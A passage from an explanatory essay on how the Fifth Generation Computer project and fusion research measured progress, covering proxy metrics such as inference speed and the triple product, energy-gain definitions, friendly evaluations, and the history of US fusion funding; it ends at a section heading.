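An experiment that Fuchi reported in 1987 shows the difference. ICOT researchers had a computer work out the grammar of three English sentences, first by an older method and then by a new one designed for parallel processing. The new method cut the time for a 21-word sentence from 112.5 seconds to 1.75, and was about 31 and 61 times faster on the other two. Part of the gain may have come from the compilers (the programs that translate code for the machine), which differed between the two methods, but none came from special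 hardware, because both methods ran on an ordinary commercial computer. The program found five possible grammatical structures for the 21-word sentence, and someone still had to pick the right one.

### What ICOT built

MITI and private companies founded ICOT in 1982. MITI paid for the research. The staff grew from about 40 researchers to about 200, including some foreign visitors, by the time of Michard (1992). Ishikawa put the number of young engineers at around 100. MITI had to negotiate the budget with the Ministry of Finance every year. Furukawa gave rounded figures for each stage:

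| Stage | Fiscal years | Purpose | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982 to 1984 | Basic technologies | About ¥8 billion |
| Intermediate | 1985 to 1988 | Small and medium-sized subsystems | About ¥22 billion |
| Final | 1989 to 1992 | A complete prototype | About ¥25 billion |

The engineers started with Prolog and built a workstation for it, the PSI, with an operating system written in an extended version of the language. The project was about parallel machines, but they found that Prolog had no way to describe processes running side by side, which Furukawa called a serious problem. ICOT found alternatives abroad, in languages by Keith Clark and Steve Gregory in London and by Ehud Shapiro in Israel. Kazunori Ueda built on these to design a simpler language called GHC, which became the core of KL1, the language of ICOT's parallel machines.

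In languages of this kind, when several rules fit, the machine commits to one and drops the rest. That makes it much easier to keep many processors busy, but the machine no longer tries the alternatives by itself, so a programmer who wants it to search through them has to write the search. ICOT had given up part of what made logic programming attractive. Furukawa nevertheless considered GHC the most important achievement behind the project's success, because it let one team work on the machines while another worked on software.

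The first parallel prototype, *Multi-PSI*, connected processors from the PSI workstation, so the engineers had to design only the network controller from scratch. The parallel inference machines (PIM) came next, in five models with different internal designs. The largest had up to 512 processors in groups of eight, with each group sharing a memory, according to *Outline of 5 modules of PIM*.

*What is PIM?*, an ICOT demonstration sheet, lists this machine's speed as about 250 million "reductions" a second. A reduction is one application of a rule in KL1, roughly one inference. The test program, "append", joins two lists. It is short and repetitive and involves no search, so it is about the easiest work for such a machine. Each processor performed 300,000 to 600,000 reductions a second. If 512 of them never had to wait for one another, they would perform between 154 and 307 million a second,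 so the 250 million figure looks like a best case.

Sten-Åke Tärnlund, a Swedish logic programmer, gave a lower figure of about 100 million LIPS. He wrote in the *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* that ICOT had exceeded its bold target, but added that these LIPS "may not quite be the original LIPS".

ICOT equated its 250 million reductions a second with 3.6 billion ordinary instructions a second, or about 14 instructions per reduction. The planners of 1981 had assumed 100 to 1,000 instructions per inference. At that rate, 3.6 billion instructions a second would equal only 3.6 to 36 million logical inferences per second (LIPS), well below the target. Some of the difference is a real achievement, since ICOT had built special instructions into the hardware so that each inference would take fewer steps. Some of it probably arises because a step in joining two lists takes less work than the inferences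 the planners had in mind. Nobody had chosen a standard program for the measurement in 1981, so there is no way to tell how much of the difference each explains.

If ICOT's figures are correct, the project reached the lower end of its speed target with about half the thousand processors it had planned. Furukawa expected machines to reach the upper end, 1 billion LIPS, by about 2000.

### How the targets shrank

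The targets for translation, speech and Go fared differently. In 1981, translation was the first application on the planners' list, with targets for vocabulary, accuracy and price. In 1987, halfway through the project, Fuchi told a machine translation conference that the project "does not directly include machine translation". It would supply techniques that translation systems might use later. Some of the work had moved to a separate national project, first conceived by the Fifth Generation planners, which was compiling large electronic dictionaries.

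By the end of the project, the official list of goals was even shorter. Furukawa's summary of the committee's 1981 proposal, reprinted by Kahaner, has two goals, to develop the hardware and software technologies for the new computers and to build a prototype with a thousand processors and a speed of 100 million to 1 billion LIPS. The speed comes from the 1981 plan, but Furukawa left out the plan's targets for what the machines should be able to do for people. His examples of what ICOT's programmers had written for the parallel machines were in circuit design, theorem proving, genetics, natural language and legal reasoning. Ueda's *Logic/Constraint Programming and Concurrency* (2018) also described the technical goal as parallel inference, a way of processing knowledge on parallel computers.

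The planners had allowed for revisions, and dropping a goal that nobody knows how to reach can be a good decision. The project kept the half that John McCarthy had called straightforward engineering and dropped most of the half that he thought too vague to schedule. But the remaining target, inference speed, was a proxy. It had mattered in 1981 because the planners expected it to lead to machines that could translate and converse, and without those goals it measured only how fast the machine ran.

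### The friends of the project

On June 3, 1992, during the conference where it presented its final results, ICOT held a closed workshop, chaired by Fuchi himself, to evaluate the project. ICOT's *Guide to the FGCS Project Evaluation Workshop* (1992) lists ten overseas speakers, each with ten minutes to speak and five for questions, followed by a buffet party and then a talk by a MITI official. The organizers had invited scientists who had "cooperated and encouraged this ten-year project", and wanted to thank them as well as hear their opinions.

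Few of these guests were neutral. The speakers included Clark and Shapiro, whose languages ICOT had built on, and Wolfgang Bibel of Darmstadt, who had known the project's leaders since 1979 and shared Fuchi's belief in logic as a foundation for computing. Ross Overbeek, an American guest, wrote in *A Report on My Visit to FGCS'92* that he had admired the project's vision for years and felt honored by the invitation. Evan Tick of the University of Oregon, who sent in a written evaluation, had spent a year at ICOT on a research grant.

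Shapiro (1992) described the event, at least partly in jest, as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the MITI officials in the room. Members of what he called the "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another to praise the project and ask for more years of ICOT, and he asked for much the same himself. The speakers had not coordinated their talks, as far as he knew, so he suggested that their agreement might mean they were right, but it could also mean that ICOT had invited people who agreed.

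Judges who understood parallel logic programming and had no stake in it would have been hard to find. MITI had also assigned a working group of Japanese researchers to evaluate the project. Some of them attended the workshop and were to consider the visitors' comments in their final report. Still, no one on the workshop program spoke for a rival approach, or for a company that had considered these machines and bought something else.

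Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, called the project an "outstanding success". He thought ICOT had shown that logic could serve as a single framework for designing both machines and software, and that parallel processing brought enormous gains. He also thought the decision to base everything on logic had succeeded in every respect. However, he saw some merit in the criticism that ICOT had tested parallel logic programming too late.

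Because the guests were friends, their criticisms deserve more weight than their praise. Most speakers thought the hardware would matter less in the long run than the software, and according to Shapiro, some called it a mistake to spend so much on machines. ICOT's software ran only on ICOT's own computers, so few people elsewhere could use it. Tärnlund was more forgiving, and thought ICOT could have justified either building its own hardware or buying more of it. In *ICOT Evaluation Report*, Tick (1992) wrote that most foreign researchers considered the vision the great success and the lack of commercially competitive hardware the main failure.

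Shapiro thought ICOT had reached its technological goals. But he and others had hoped that by 1992 it would have shown beyond doubt that logic programming was better than the alternatives, and that commercial applications would be well on their way. ICOT's programs showed "the practicality of the approach, but not its conclusive superiority". He blamed a shortage of time and, even more, the artificial setting. ICOT's researchers had written applications to show off the system, but he believed the people who needed the applications should write them.

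The project lacked a test of whether people would use its system. Shapiro suggested that ICOT fund one by giving grants to outside research groups to try the system on their own problems. Fifty grants of ¥10 million each would cost ¥500 million a year, about a tenth of MITI's average annual spending on the project. If ICOT had done something like this midway through, it might have learned in time whether anyone wanted the special machines.

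The Swedish evaluators Haridi and Sundström, in *Some Reflections on the Fifth Generation Project*, pointed out that MITI had set up ICOT with a fixed term and a staff mostly on temporary loan from industry. They argued that under those conditions ICOT could not get the most out of both science and industry, and had to compromise. Lending engineers also did not commit the companies to much. The evaluation *Report on FGCS Project* asked whether ICOT had tried hard enough to win the manufacturers' real support, but predicted that the manufacturers would want engineers with ICOT's skills once they began designing parallel systems.

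### Did the project fail at its own goal?

Two days after the workshop, The New York Times reported that the project was "fizzling to a close". Thayer Watkins of San José State University reproduces the article in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The article said the project had missed many of its ambitious goals and had not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. It also said that the path Japan chose had seemed wise in 1982, but that the computer industry had since moved in another direction. Fuchi told the paper that people had called the project reckless ten years earlier and were now criticizing it for failing to reach "such grand goals".

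Some Japanese authors replied that this was the wrong standard. *Japan's technology policy* (Nakamura and Shibuya, 1996) says that improving Japan's industrial competitiveness "was never the goal of the project" and that the government paid for basic research to benefit the international community. It judges the project by its influence on academic research, its benefits to other countries, and whether it filled a gap that private companies leave when they can't keep the gains from research to themselves. It concludes that the project fulfilled its main purpose.

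The 1981 plan contradicts the word "never". JIPDEC listed meeting international competition as one of four social needs the computers should serve. The planners expected the project to help Japan's computer industry develop more creative technology and to give the country "bargaining power". They also expected the new machines to become the core computers of the 1990s, which would almost certainly have required someone to sell them.

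But the other purpose that Nakamura and Shibuya described was already in the 1981 plan. International contribution appears there beside competition, and the planners wanted Japan to stop playing "catch-up" and do original research. Shapiro later found the same idea in a report he had written after visiting ICOT in 1982, where he described the project as an answer to the accusation that Japan exploited foreign knowledge and gave nothing back. He had also written that the machines should suit the major computer applications of the next decade. Furukawa, too, recalled talk of moving away from competitiveness through catching up. That is a narrower change than giving up on competitiveness, since a country can also compete by being first.

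Foreigners may also have judged the project by a standard of their own. According to Garvey (2020), *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, Japan's announcement in 1981 started a global AI arms race that lasted more than a decade. People who feared that Japan was about to overtake the American computer industry would count anything less as a failure. But the planners had set no market share to win and no date for overtaking American companies, and they had recommended publicity abroad to prevent misconceptions about the project.

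That explains some of the tone of 1992, but not the whole verdict. The planners themselves, not foreign journalists, had promised machines that would talk, translate and show common sense. They did so in an English document they distributed abroad, which also spoke of eventually reaching a standard "comparable to human brain". They placed that last aim well beyond the ten-year target, but the translation system and the speech typewriter were due within the ten years. A critic using only Japanese sources could reach the newspaper's conclusion about those two goals.

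The project ended on its extended schedule in March 1993, without being canceled. MITI had planned for ten years, and halfway through the final stage it added an eleventh so that ICOT could evaluate and improve the complete system. A JIPDEC director whom Kahaner quotes said the project had met its objectives "to a certain extent". MITI made the software free to anyone who wanted it, and a two-year follow-on project adapted KL1 to ordinary Unix computers. Kumon and Hatazawa (1994), both ICOT researchers, measured how the language ran on standard workstations compared with the machines ICOT had built for it.

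## How is progress toward fusion power measured?

Fusion researchers measure progress with a single number, the triple product, which is tied much more closely to their goal than inferences per second was to the Fifth Generation's. It is derived from the conditions the fuel must meet to keep itself hot.

In 1955, John Lawson, of Britain's Atomic Energy Research Establishment, made the basic calculation for measuring progress toward fusion power. Wurzel and Hsu (2021) went through it again in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* and used it to compare experiments going back to the 1950s. They generally included only results from peer-reviewed publications. Both then worked for an American agency that funds energy technology.

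### The Lawson condition

The easiest fuel to use is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Their nuclei repel each other and fuse only if they collide very fast, so the fuel must be extremely hot. At such temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have come loose from the nuclei.

Each fusion reaction releases 17.6 million electronvolts of energy. A neutron carries off 14.1 million and leaves the plasma. A helium nucleus gets the other 3.5 million, and it can stay and heat the fuel around it. The fuel keeps itself hot if the helium nuclei supply heat at least as fast as the plasma loses it. Leaving out radiation for the moment, the calculation has three steps:

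1. *Heating.* Let n be the number of nuclei per cubic meter, half of them deuterium and half tritium. The number of reactions per second in a cubic meter is n/2 × n/2 × R, where R (the reactivity) expresses how readily the nuclei fuse at a given temperature. If each reaction leaves an energy E in the plasma, the heating is n²RE/4.
2. *Losses.* At temperature T, a cubic meter of plasma holds an amount of heat equal to 3nT. The energy confinement time, τ, is the time the plasma would take to lose that much heat at its current rate. It therefore loses 3nT/τ every second.
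3. *Balance.* The heating must at least equal the losses, so n²RE/4 ≥ 3nT/τ. Rearranging gives

nτ ≥ 12T/(RE)

The right side depends only on temperature, because E is constant and R varies only with T. So each temperature has a minimum value of density times confinement time. This is the Lawson condition for ignition, the point at which the fuel needs no more external heating.

A hot plasma also loses energy as radiation. Physicists measure its temperature in thousands of electronvolts (keV), and 1 keV is about 11.6 million degrees Celsius. Below about 4.3 keV, or 50 million degrees, the plasma radiates more energy than the helium nuclei supply, however dense or well insulated it is. Wurzel and Hsu account for this radiation and find that ignition requires an nτ of at least 1.6 × 10²⁰ seconds per cubic meter, a minimum that occurs at 26 keV.

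Fusion machines look so different because higher density can make up for shorter confinement time, and vice versa. A magnetic machine holds a very thin plasma and is designed to keep its heat in for seconds. A laser machine crushes a tiny capsule of fuel to an enormous density for about a tenth of a billionth of a second.

In a magnetic machine the hardest limit is usually pressure, which depends on density times temperature. Researchers therefore multiply the Lawson condition by T to get the *triple product*, nTτ. Ignition requires a triple product of at least 2.9 × 10²¹ keV seconds per cubic meter, and this minimum occurs at 14 keV, or about 160 million degrees. A plasma at that temperature with 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic meter, about one for every 250,000 molecules in the same volume of air, would need an energy confinement time of 2.9 × 10²¹ ÷ (14 × 10²⁰), or about two seconds.

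### Gain depends on which energy one counts

A power station also has to produce much more energy than it uses. *Scientific gain*, or Q, is the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. Wurzel and Hsu count all the heating that enters the reaction vessel, including any that the fuel does not absorb. A Q of 1 is scientific breakeven. *Wall-plug gain* is the fusion energy released divided by the electricity the whole facility draws. *Engineering gain* is the electricity a power station sends out divided by the electricity it uses to run the fusion process.

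These figures can be very far apart, as they were for the best-known fusion experiment of recent years. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, fires 192 laser beams into a small metal can. The can turns the light into X-rays, which blow off the outside of a fuel capsule and drive the rest inward. On December 5, 2022, a NIF shot became the first in any laboratory to reach scientific breakeven. The laser delivered 2.05 megajoules and the fuel released 3.15, according to the laboratory's *National Ignition Facility* (2024).

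Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* gives about 250 kilojoules for the energy that reached the capsule and 300 megajoules for the electricity that powered the laser. Hurricane (2024), a Livermore physicist, gives 10 to 20 kilojoules as the usual amount that ends up in the fuel itself. Dividing 3.15 megajoules by each of these produces four different gains:

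| Energy counted as input | Amount | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Energy in the fuel itself (usual range) | 0.01 to 0.02 MJ | About 160 to 315 |
| X-rays reaching the capsule | 0.25 MJ | About 13 |
| Laser light entering the target | 2.05 MJ | 1.54 |
| Electricity for the laser | 300 MJ | About 0.01 |

All four figures are correct, but only the last is about electricity. Their names also vary. Hurricane calls the last one engineering gain, while Wurzel and Hsu call it wall-plug gain.

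NIF has no turbine, but it is easy to work out what one would have added. The shot released 5.2 megajoules of heat, counting the laser energy, and a steam turbine might turn 40 percent of that into electricity. That makes about 2.1 megajoules, or less than 1 percent of what the laser had used. For a power station in general, Wurzel and Hsu give the formula

engineering gain = a × b × (Q + 1) − 1

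where a is the share of the heat that becomes electricity and b is the share of the station's own electricity that reaches the fuel or target as heating. The engineering gain is zero when the station makes just enough electricity to run itself. At NIF, b was about 0.7 percent, so a station with the same laser would need a Q of about 365 to get that far.

This is a little unfair to laser fusion, because NIF's laser "wasn't designed to be efficient", as a NIF scientist said when the government announced the result (transcript by Rev, 2022). Wurzel and Hsu assume that a power station's laser would be about 10 percent efficient, which lowers the Q needed for zero engineering gain to 24. They estimate that a practical laser station would need a Q of about 100, while a magnetic one would need about 20 because its heating systems waste less electricity.

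Wurzel and Hsu reserve the phrase "Kitty Hawk moment" for a wall-plug gain of 1. Dostert had made the same comparison about his translation program in 1954, after the demonstration. Wurzel and Hsu set a numerical threshold before any machine had reached it, so outsiders will be able to tell when one does.

### The experimental record

The most successful magnetic machine so far is the tokamak, a ring-shaped vessel that Soviet physicists invented. Its triple product rose enormously between the late 1960s and the mid-1990s. Wurzel and Hsu (2025) updated their record of this progress in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, and the table shows some of the main results. The triple products for JET in 1997 and for SPARC come from multiplying the density, temperature and confinement time the paper lists.

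| Machine | Year | Triple product (keV s/m³) | Scientific gain (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-3, Soviet Union | 1969 | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | None listed |
| Alcator C, United States | 1984 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | None listed |
| TFTR, United States | 1994 | 5.3 × 10²⁰ | 0.28 |
| TFTR, United States | 1995 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | 0.16 |
| JET, Europe | 1997 | 4.7 × 10²⁰ | 0.63 |
| JET, Europe | 2021 | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.38 |
| SPARC, United States (private) | 2027, projected | 6.2 × 10²¹ | Goal of 2 |
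| ITER, international | 2039, projected | 7.4 × 10²¹ | Goal of 10 |

From 1969 to 1995, the triple product grew about 40,000-fold, doubling roughly every 20 months. Over the next thirty years, no tokamak beat the 1995 figure. IFP's *Will We Ever Get Fusion Power?* (2024), an essay from an American think tank, explains that going much further required a larger machine, and governments had canceled or delayed the proposed ones.

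Fusion experiments can improve in other ways while the records for gain and triple product stand. JET's last tritium campaigns, in 2021 and 2023, aimed to produce longer pulses and rehearse for ITER, and Wurzel and Hsu note that they were not designed to set records for either measure. They did set records for the total energy from a single shot, first 59 and then 69 megajoules. Judged only by energy released, JET would appear to have made steady progress, but its Q was well below its 1997 level.

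Supporters of fusion often point out that the triple product rose as fast as the performance of computer chips, which doubles about every two years. IFP's essay calls this comparison misleading because chips already worked when they began to improve, while a machine that barely works is still useless after its performance doubles. Young technologies that succeeded often improved much faster. Marconi increased the range of radio about 370,000-fold in seven years, and the output of fission reactors rose 20-million-fold in twelve.

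The essay is right that the speed of the rise proves little, but its own examples have the same weakness, since they also measure how far a technology has come from a nearly arbitrary starting point. Fusion has a known threshold, so we can measure how far it still has to go. A realistic tokamak, whose plasma is uneven and contains impurities, breaks even at a triple product of roughly 10²¹. T-3's triple product was about 50,000 times lower. TFTR was close to the threshold by 1995, and the planned figures for SPARC and ITER are well above it.

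Laser fusion progressed later. In September 2013, a NIF shot released 14 kilojoules of fusion energy, less than 1 percent of the laser energy. On April 7, 2025, a shot released 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy, a gain of 4.13 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). That was about 600 times the fusion energy of the 2013 shot, with only about 15 percent more laser energy. *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton, 2026) still listed the April shot as the record in February 2026.

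The heat from that record shot would make a little over one kilowatt-hour of electricity. Even a 10 percent efficient laser would have needed about five times that much to fire the shot. Brunton, who directs NIF, expects an upgraded laser to produce more than 30 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.6 megajoules of laser light, beginning in 2032 if the upgrade is funded. That would be a gain of about 12, half of what a power station with a 10 percent efficient laser would need to run itself.

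### How far the numbers can be trusted

Outsiders can check the physical quantities that make up the triple product, including temperature. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported temperatures in their tokamaks that foreign colleagues found hard to believe. The Soviets invited a British team, which confirmed the results in 1969 with a new laser thermometer, and other countries quickly began building tokamaks.

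People can still get the quantities wrong. According to IFP's essay, British researchers announced in 1957 that their ZETA machine had achieved fusion, but withdrew the claim a few months later. A few stray fast particles had made the whole plasma look hotter than it was.

Wurzel and Hsu also warn that advocates of a design sometimes overstate its triple product by using the pulse length instead of the energy confinement time, especially in unpublished material. In one JET shot in 2023, researchers averaged the fusion power over five seconds, but the energy confinement time was only 0.23 seconds. Using five seconds in the formula would have made the triple product about 22 times too high.

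JET and a Japanese tokamak, JT-60U, reported gains (Q) above 1 in the 1990s, but these were estimates of what the machines would have achieved with tritium in the fuel. The 2025 update counts only fusion energy that an experiment actually released, and by that measure no magnetic machine has reached breakeven.

The triple product is also flawed because it treats temperature as interchangeable with density and confinement time. Those two can be traded for each other, but the fuel burns well only within a certain range of temperatures. In 1994 TFTR had a slightly higher triple product than JET did in 1997, but less than half the gain. TFTR's plasma was at about 44 keV, against JET's 28, and Wurzel and Hsu expect gain to follow the triple product only between about 10 and 30 keV.

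A triple product can make an experiment look closer to breakeven than it is. The American experiment MagLIF reached 1.1 × 10²¹, which looks like breakeven on a chart, but its fuel was at only 2.6 keV, far too cool for breakeven. Judging a claimed triple product therefore also requires knowing the temperature.

Comparing magnetic with laser machines is harder still, because "confinement time" means something different in each. Wurzel and Hsu changed how they handle it for laser experiments between their two papers, which tripled both NIF's values and the threshold for ignition. The triple product stops being useful once laser fuel ignites, because the burning fuel flies apart sooner and the best shots have lower triple products than some weaker ones. Wurzel and Hsu's record of NIF's triple product ends in August 2021, and they use Q from then on.

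That August shot also shows the value of agreeing early on a test for success. Laser researchers had used "ignition" in several senses, so in 1997 a National Academies committee defined it as more fusion energy out than laser energy in. In the 2021 shot, the fuel began to heat itself and burn outward, which is ignition in one reasonable sense, but it released only about 70 percent as much energy as the laser delivered, so it did not meet the 1997 definition. The December 2022 shot did, and nobody had to argue afterward about which definition to use.

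Researchers can know the threshold the fuel must reach without knowing what kind of machine will get it there. Kim Budil, Livermore's director, recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026) that John Nuckolls, who proposed the method in the 1960s, expected it to take about 1,000 joules of laser energy, but it took about two million. The theory of what the fuel had to do was sound, but the simple models of the time left out much of what goes wrong before the fuel reaches the threshold.

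### What the measure leaves out

Wurzel and Hsu (2021) warned that the Lawson criterion is "only one of many equally important factors" in judging whether a fusion design will become commercial. They described three kinds of progress: energy gain, economics, and public acceptance. The last two depend on things the triple product does not measure.

An experiment can set a record for energy gain using tritium fuel from elsewhere, but a fusion power station would need to make its own. Tritium is radioactive, with a half-life of about 12 years, and hardly any occurs in nature. The usual plan is to surround the plasma with lithium, which turns into tritium and helium when neutrons hit it. But each fusion reaction uses up one tritium nucleus and releases only one neutron, so a station that lost even a few neutrons would slowly run out of fuel unless its designers added a material that multiplies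 them.

The neutrons also carry 80 percent of the energy, and they damage the inside of the machine and make it radioactive. A better score can make both problems worse, because more fusion produces more neutrons. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory reports that some equipment at NIF needs hardening against the more extreme radiation from high-yield shots.

NIF has also had trouble with reliability. Debris was damaging the final optics, so the laboratory lowered the laser's maximum energy from 2.2 to 1.9 megajoules while it refurbished the 32 worst-affected beamlines. The record gain of 4.13 doesn't reflect these problems because it needed only one good shot. A laser power station would have to repeat such a shot several times a second for years.

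Finally, the electricity has to be cheap enough to sell. A high gain helps, because the station uses less of its own output, but gain doesn't account for the cost of the magnets or lasers, or for how often the station must close for repairs. Robert Hirsch, who ran the American fusion program in the 1970s and pushed for TFTR, said in 1985 that the tokamak was probably impractical as a power station because of its complicated geometry. TFTR set its record triple product ten years later. If Hirsch was right, the program was getting closer to breakeven with a machine that no electricity company would want, and this problem could not have been detected by measuring the triple product.

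Many private investors seem to share the worry. Wurzel and Hsu observed in 2021 that most fusion companies had chosen designs with lower triple products than tokamaks or laser machines because the companies expected these designs to be cheaper or easier for the public to accept. One of these companies, Zap Energy, passes a current through a column of plasma and needs no large magnets. Its best published triple product in the 2025 update is 1.2 × 10¹⁸, and even an ideal plasma would need one nearly 400 times higher to break even. Its investors know roughly how much the triple product must rise, but the savings they hope for are much harder to measure before someone builds a power station.

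## Why have governments kept paying for fusion after missed dates?

Governments have rarely made fusion funding depend on the dates researchers gave them. In the 1970s, the United States Congress responded to slipping dates by adding money. In the 1990s, it cut the budget by a third and asked for science rather than a reactor, but it kept funding fusion. *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000), written for Congress's research service, traces these decisions through 42 years of committee reports.

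### The first forecasts

Lyman Spitzer, who started the American program at Princeton in 1951, planned a series of three machines. According to IFP's essay, he expected to know within four years whether controlled fusion was possible, and to have something like a prototype power reactor within ten. He also assumed that the work would stop if the plasma turned out to be hard to confine. The first machine reached only about half its intended temperature and lost its plasma far faster than theory predicted. But the government raised its annual fusion spending from $1.1 million in 1953 to nearly $30 million in 1958, partly because researchers feared that the Soviet Union was ahead.

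British researchers had similar hopes for ZETA, a ring-shaped machine that squeezed its plasma with an electric current, but in 1958 they had to withdraw their claim that it had produced fusion. Later that year the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union made their research public, revealing that all three were stuck on the same problem. Richard Post, who led the work at Livermore, recalled in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Project Sherwood and magnetic fusion* that people had by then accepted that the effort "would be long and difficult".

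Congress responded by holding the budget roughly level. Twice in the early 1960s it told the Atomic Energy Commission to choose among the five designs it was funding, but the commission refused because it thought it was too early. In 1964 the congressional committee in charge wrote that the new knowledge of plasma physics was enough to justify the investment, a reason that didn't depend on building a reactor. Two years later ALPAC made a similar distinction between scientific and practical grounds for funding, but used it to end most of the practical work on machine translation.

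### A date for every budget

The Soviet tokamak results of 1969 and the oil crisis of 1973 made fusion look more feasible and more urgent. American funding rose from just under $24 million in 1967 to $316 million in 1977.

In these years the program could get more money even after its target date slipped. In 1974 the commission told Congress that a demonstration reactor would come in the late 1990s rather than the mid-1990s, and the committee raised the program's authorized budget. By 1976 the date had slipped to between 2005 and 2010. The committee called the slippage "unacceptable", told the program to aim for the late 1990s again, and added funds.

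The program's managers then set out what each date would cost. ERDA's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976), from the agency that had taken over the commission's research, describes five levels of funding:

| Level | Pace | Demonstration reactor | Total cost from 1978 (1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Steady research | Perhaps never | None given |
| II | Slow growth | Early 21st century | $16.2 billion |
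| III | Aggressive | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Accelerated | Early to mid-1990s | $14.8 billion |
| V | Maximum effective effort | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

Going slowly would have let Congress spend less in any one year, but it would not have saved money overall, because the government would have had to run the laboratories for more years.

The planners made the reactor dates depend on results as well as funding, though people often remember only the funding. They meant to rate the physics and engineering of tokamaks as good, fair or poor in 1979. At the third funding level, good results would lead to a reactor in 1995, fair results to one in 1998, and a more pessimistic path to one in 2005. Poor results would lead to a reassessment in 1982, with no date for a reactor, rather than to the end of the program. The plan was still more careful than most forecasts in the field.

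### A law with a deadline

In the *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980*, Congress directed the Department of Energy to have an engineering test machine running by 1990 and a demonstration plant around 2000. Congress also stated as a finding that progress was "limited by the funds made available rather than technical barriers". In *Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act of 1980 Statement on Signing H.R. 6308*, Carter (1980) wrote that there was "considerable confidence" in achieving controlled fusion. But the department had argued against an earlier version of the bill as unrealistically ambitious, according to Physics Today's *Congress authorizes faster magnetic-fusion program* (1980).

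The act also set an easier goal than the planners of 1976 had. They wanted a demonstration reactor that produced power at a competitive cost, but under the act the plant "need not be economically competitive" with other sources. A plant could therefore have met the date Congress had agreed on without showing that anyone would want to buy its electricity.

The Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act provided no money for the years after 1981. Congress wrote in the act that the program's budget needed to grow by 25 percent in each of the next two years and double within seven, but it had to approve that money separately. GAO's *Status of DOE's Implementation of the Magnetic Fusion Energy Engineering Act* (1983), a report by Congress's auditors, puts funding at $451 million in fiscal 1982, about 8 percent below the level the act called for, and $466 million in 1983, 24 percent below.

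By then the department had dropped the engineering machine and the demonstration plant. It planned to build one reactor of intermediate size and leave the rest, including a demonstration plant, to industry. But industry representatives told the auditors that companies would not commit large sums until somebody had built a prototype that showed fusion could be commercial.

Some of the cuts also ended work that a reactor would need. The department halted a facility for testing how materials withstand fusion neutrons. Its research director said the facility could have produced the necessary data in three to five years, while the smaller one that remained would take 500 to 2,000 years.

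### The machine that never ran

Livermore's mirror machine was one of the most expensive projects lost to the falling budgets. A magnetic mirror is a straight tube with stronger magnetic fields at its ends, meant to reflect escaping plasma back toward the middle. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory built a large one between 1977 and 1986 at a cost of $372 million, though a congressman told a hearing in 1986 that the government had invested $350 million, and The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* gives $246 million.

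About 300 people attended the dedication of the Mirror Fusion Test Facility on February 21, 1986. Beautiful Public Data's *The Mirror Fusion Test Facility* quotes Energy Secretary John Herrington's letter for the occasion. He congratulated the team on its remarkable new facility and told them it would go into standby because "we must bring the deficit under control". The laboratory never switched it on. Workers took some of its parts for other projects and scrapped the rest in 1998.

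Edwin Kintner, who had run the federal fusion program, later said he had wanted the tokamak researchers to "look over their shoulders". There was a good case for giving the tokamak a rival. The department told the auditors in 1983 that it would not choose a design for the next reactor until it had tested mirrors and tokamaks to a comparable level. According to *Mirror Fusion Test Facility (MFTF-B)*, the mirror team expected its machine to start in 1988 and come close to scientific breakeven.

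Mirrors were about three years behind tokamaks by the early 1980s, so cutting them was reasonable when money was short. But by February 1986 the government had already paid to build a large one. It could have learned whether the machine worked by paying only to run it, but chose not to. The shutdown is therefore poor evidence against the design.

### From energy to science

In 1984, U.S. Energy Department officials told Congress that practical fusion power was 40 to 50 years away. The next year, the department's *Magnetic Fusion Program Plan* (1985) changed the goal to establishing "the scientific and technological base required for fusion energy" and gave no year for a reactor. The head of energy research said the main reason for the change was that the energy crisis had eased, and added that some problems had been harder than expected.

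Budgets then fell, and the department's request dropped from $483 million for fiscal 1985 to $333 million for 1987. It canceled one successor to the Princeton tokamak in 1990 and a cheaper one in 1991. Designers then proposed a third, costing about $700 million. In 1995 the Office of Technology Assessment, another congressional agency, warned that a prototype power plant would take tens of billions of dollars over several decades.

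Congress made the largest cut to the fusion program in fiscal 1996. The program had received $372.6 million for fiscal 1995, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee, and the Department of Energy requested $366.0 million for 1996. The House Appropriations Committee said it could not fund the department's plans because it had a mandate to reduce the deficit. The two houses settled on $244.1 million, 34 percent less than the year before and 33 percent less than the request. (Rowberg gives the cut as 40 percent, which doesn't match these figures.) The final amount was also 23.7 percent below what a panel of the president's science advisers had recommended, according to the American Institute of Physics.

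Congress cut the program's budget by a third at about the time Princeton's tokamak set its record triple product, the program's main proxy measure. The timing suggests that Congress wasn't judging the program by that measure. The cut ended the third proposed tokamak and led to the closure of the Princeton machine.

Congress told the department to restructure the program around fusion science, alternative designs and better materials. The AIP reported that an advisory committee wrote a new mission in January 1996 that moved away from power production. The program changed its name from magnetic fusion energy to fusion energy sciences, and in 1998 moved to the department's science budget. At a hearing in March 1996, the chairman of the House subcommittee, Dana Rohrabacher, complained of a "40-year, $14 billion" program that ignored budget realities, but the AIP found general support at the hearing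 for continuing the smaller program.

The redirection was incomplete. In 2003 the budget was $248.4 million, almost the same as in 1996, and the Senate Appropriations Committee still described fusion as a long-term energy source. Rowberg doubts that Congress would have paid so much for plasma physics alone. The hope of energy made the research worth more than ordinary physics, and labeling it science let the program continue without giving a date for producing that energy.

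### The laser's second purpose

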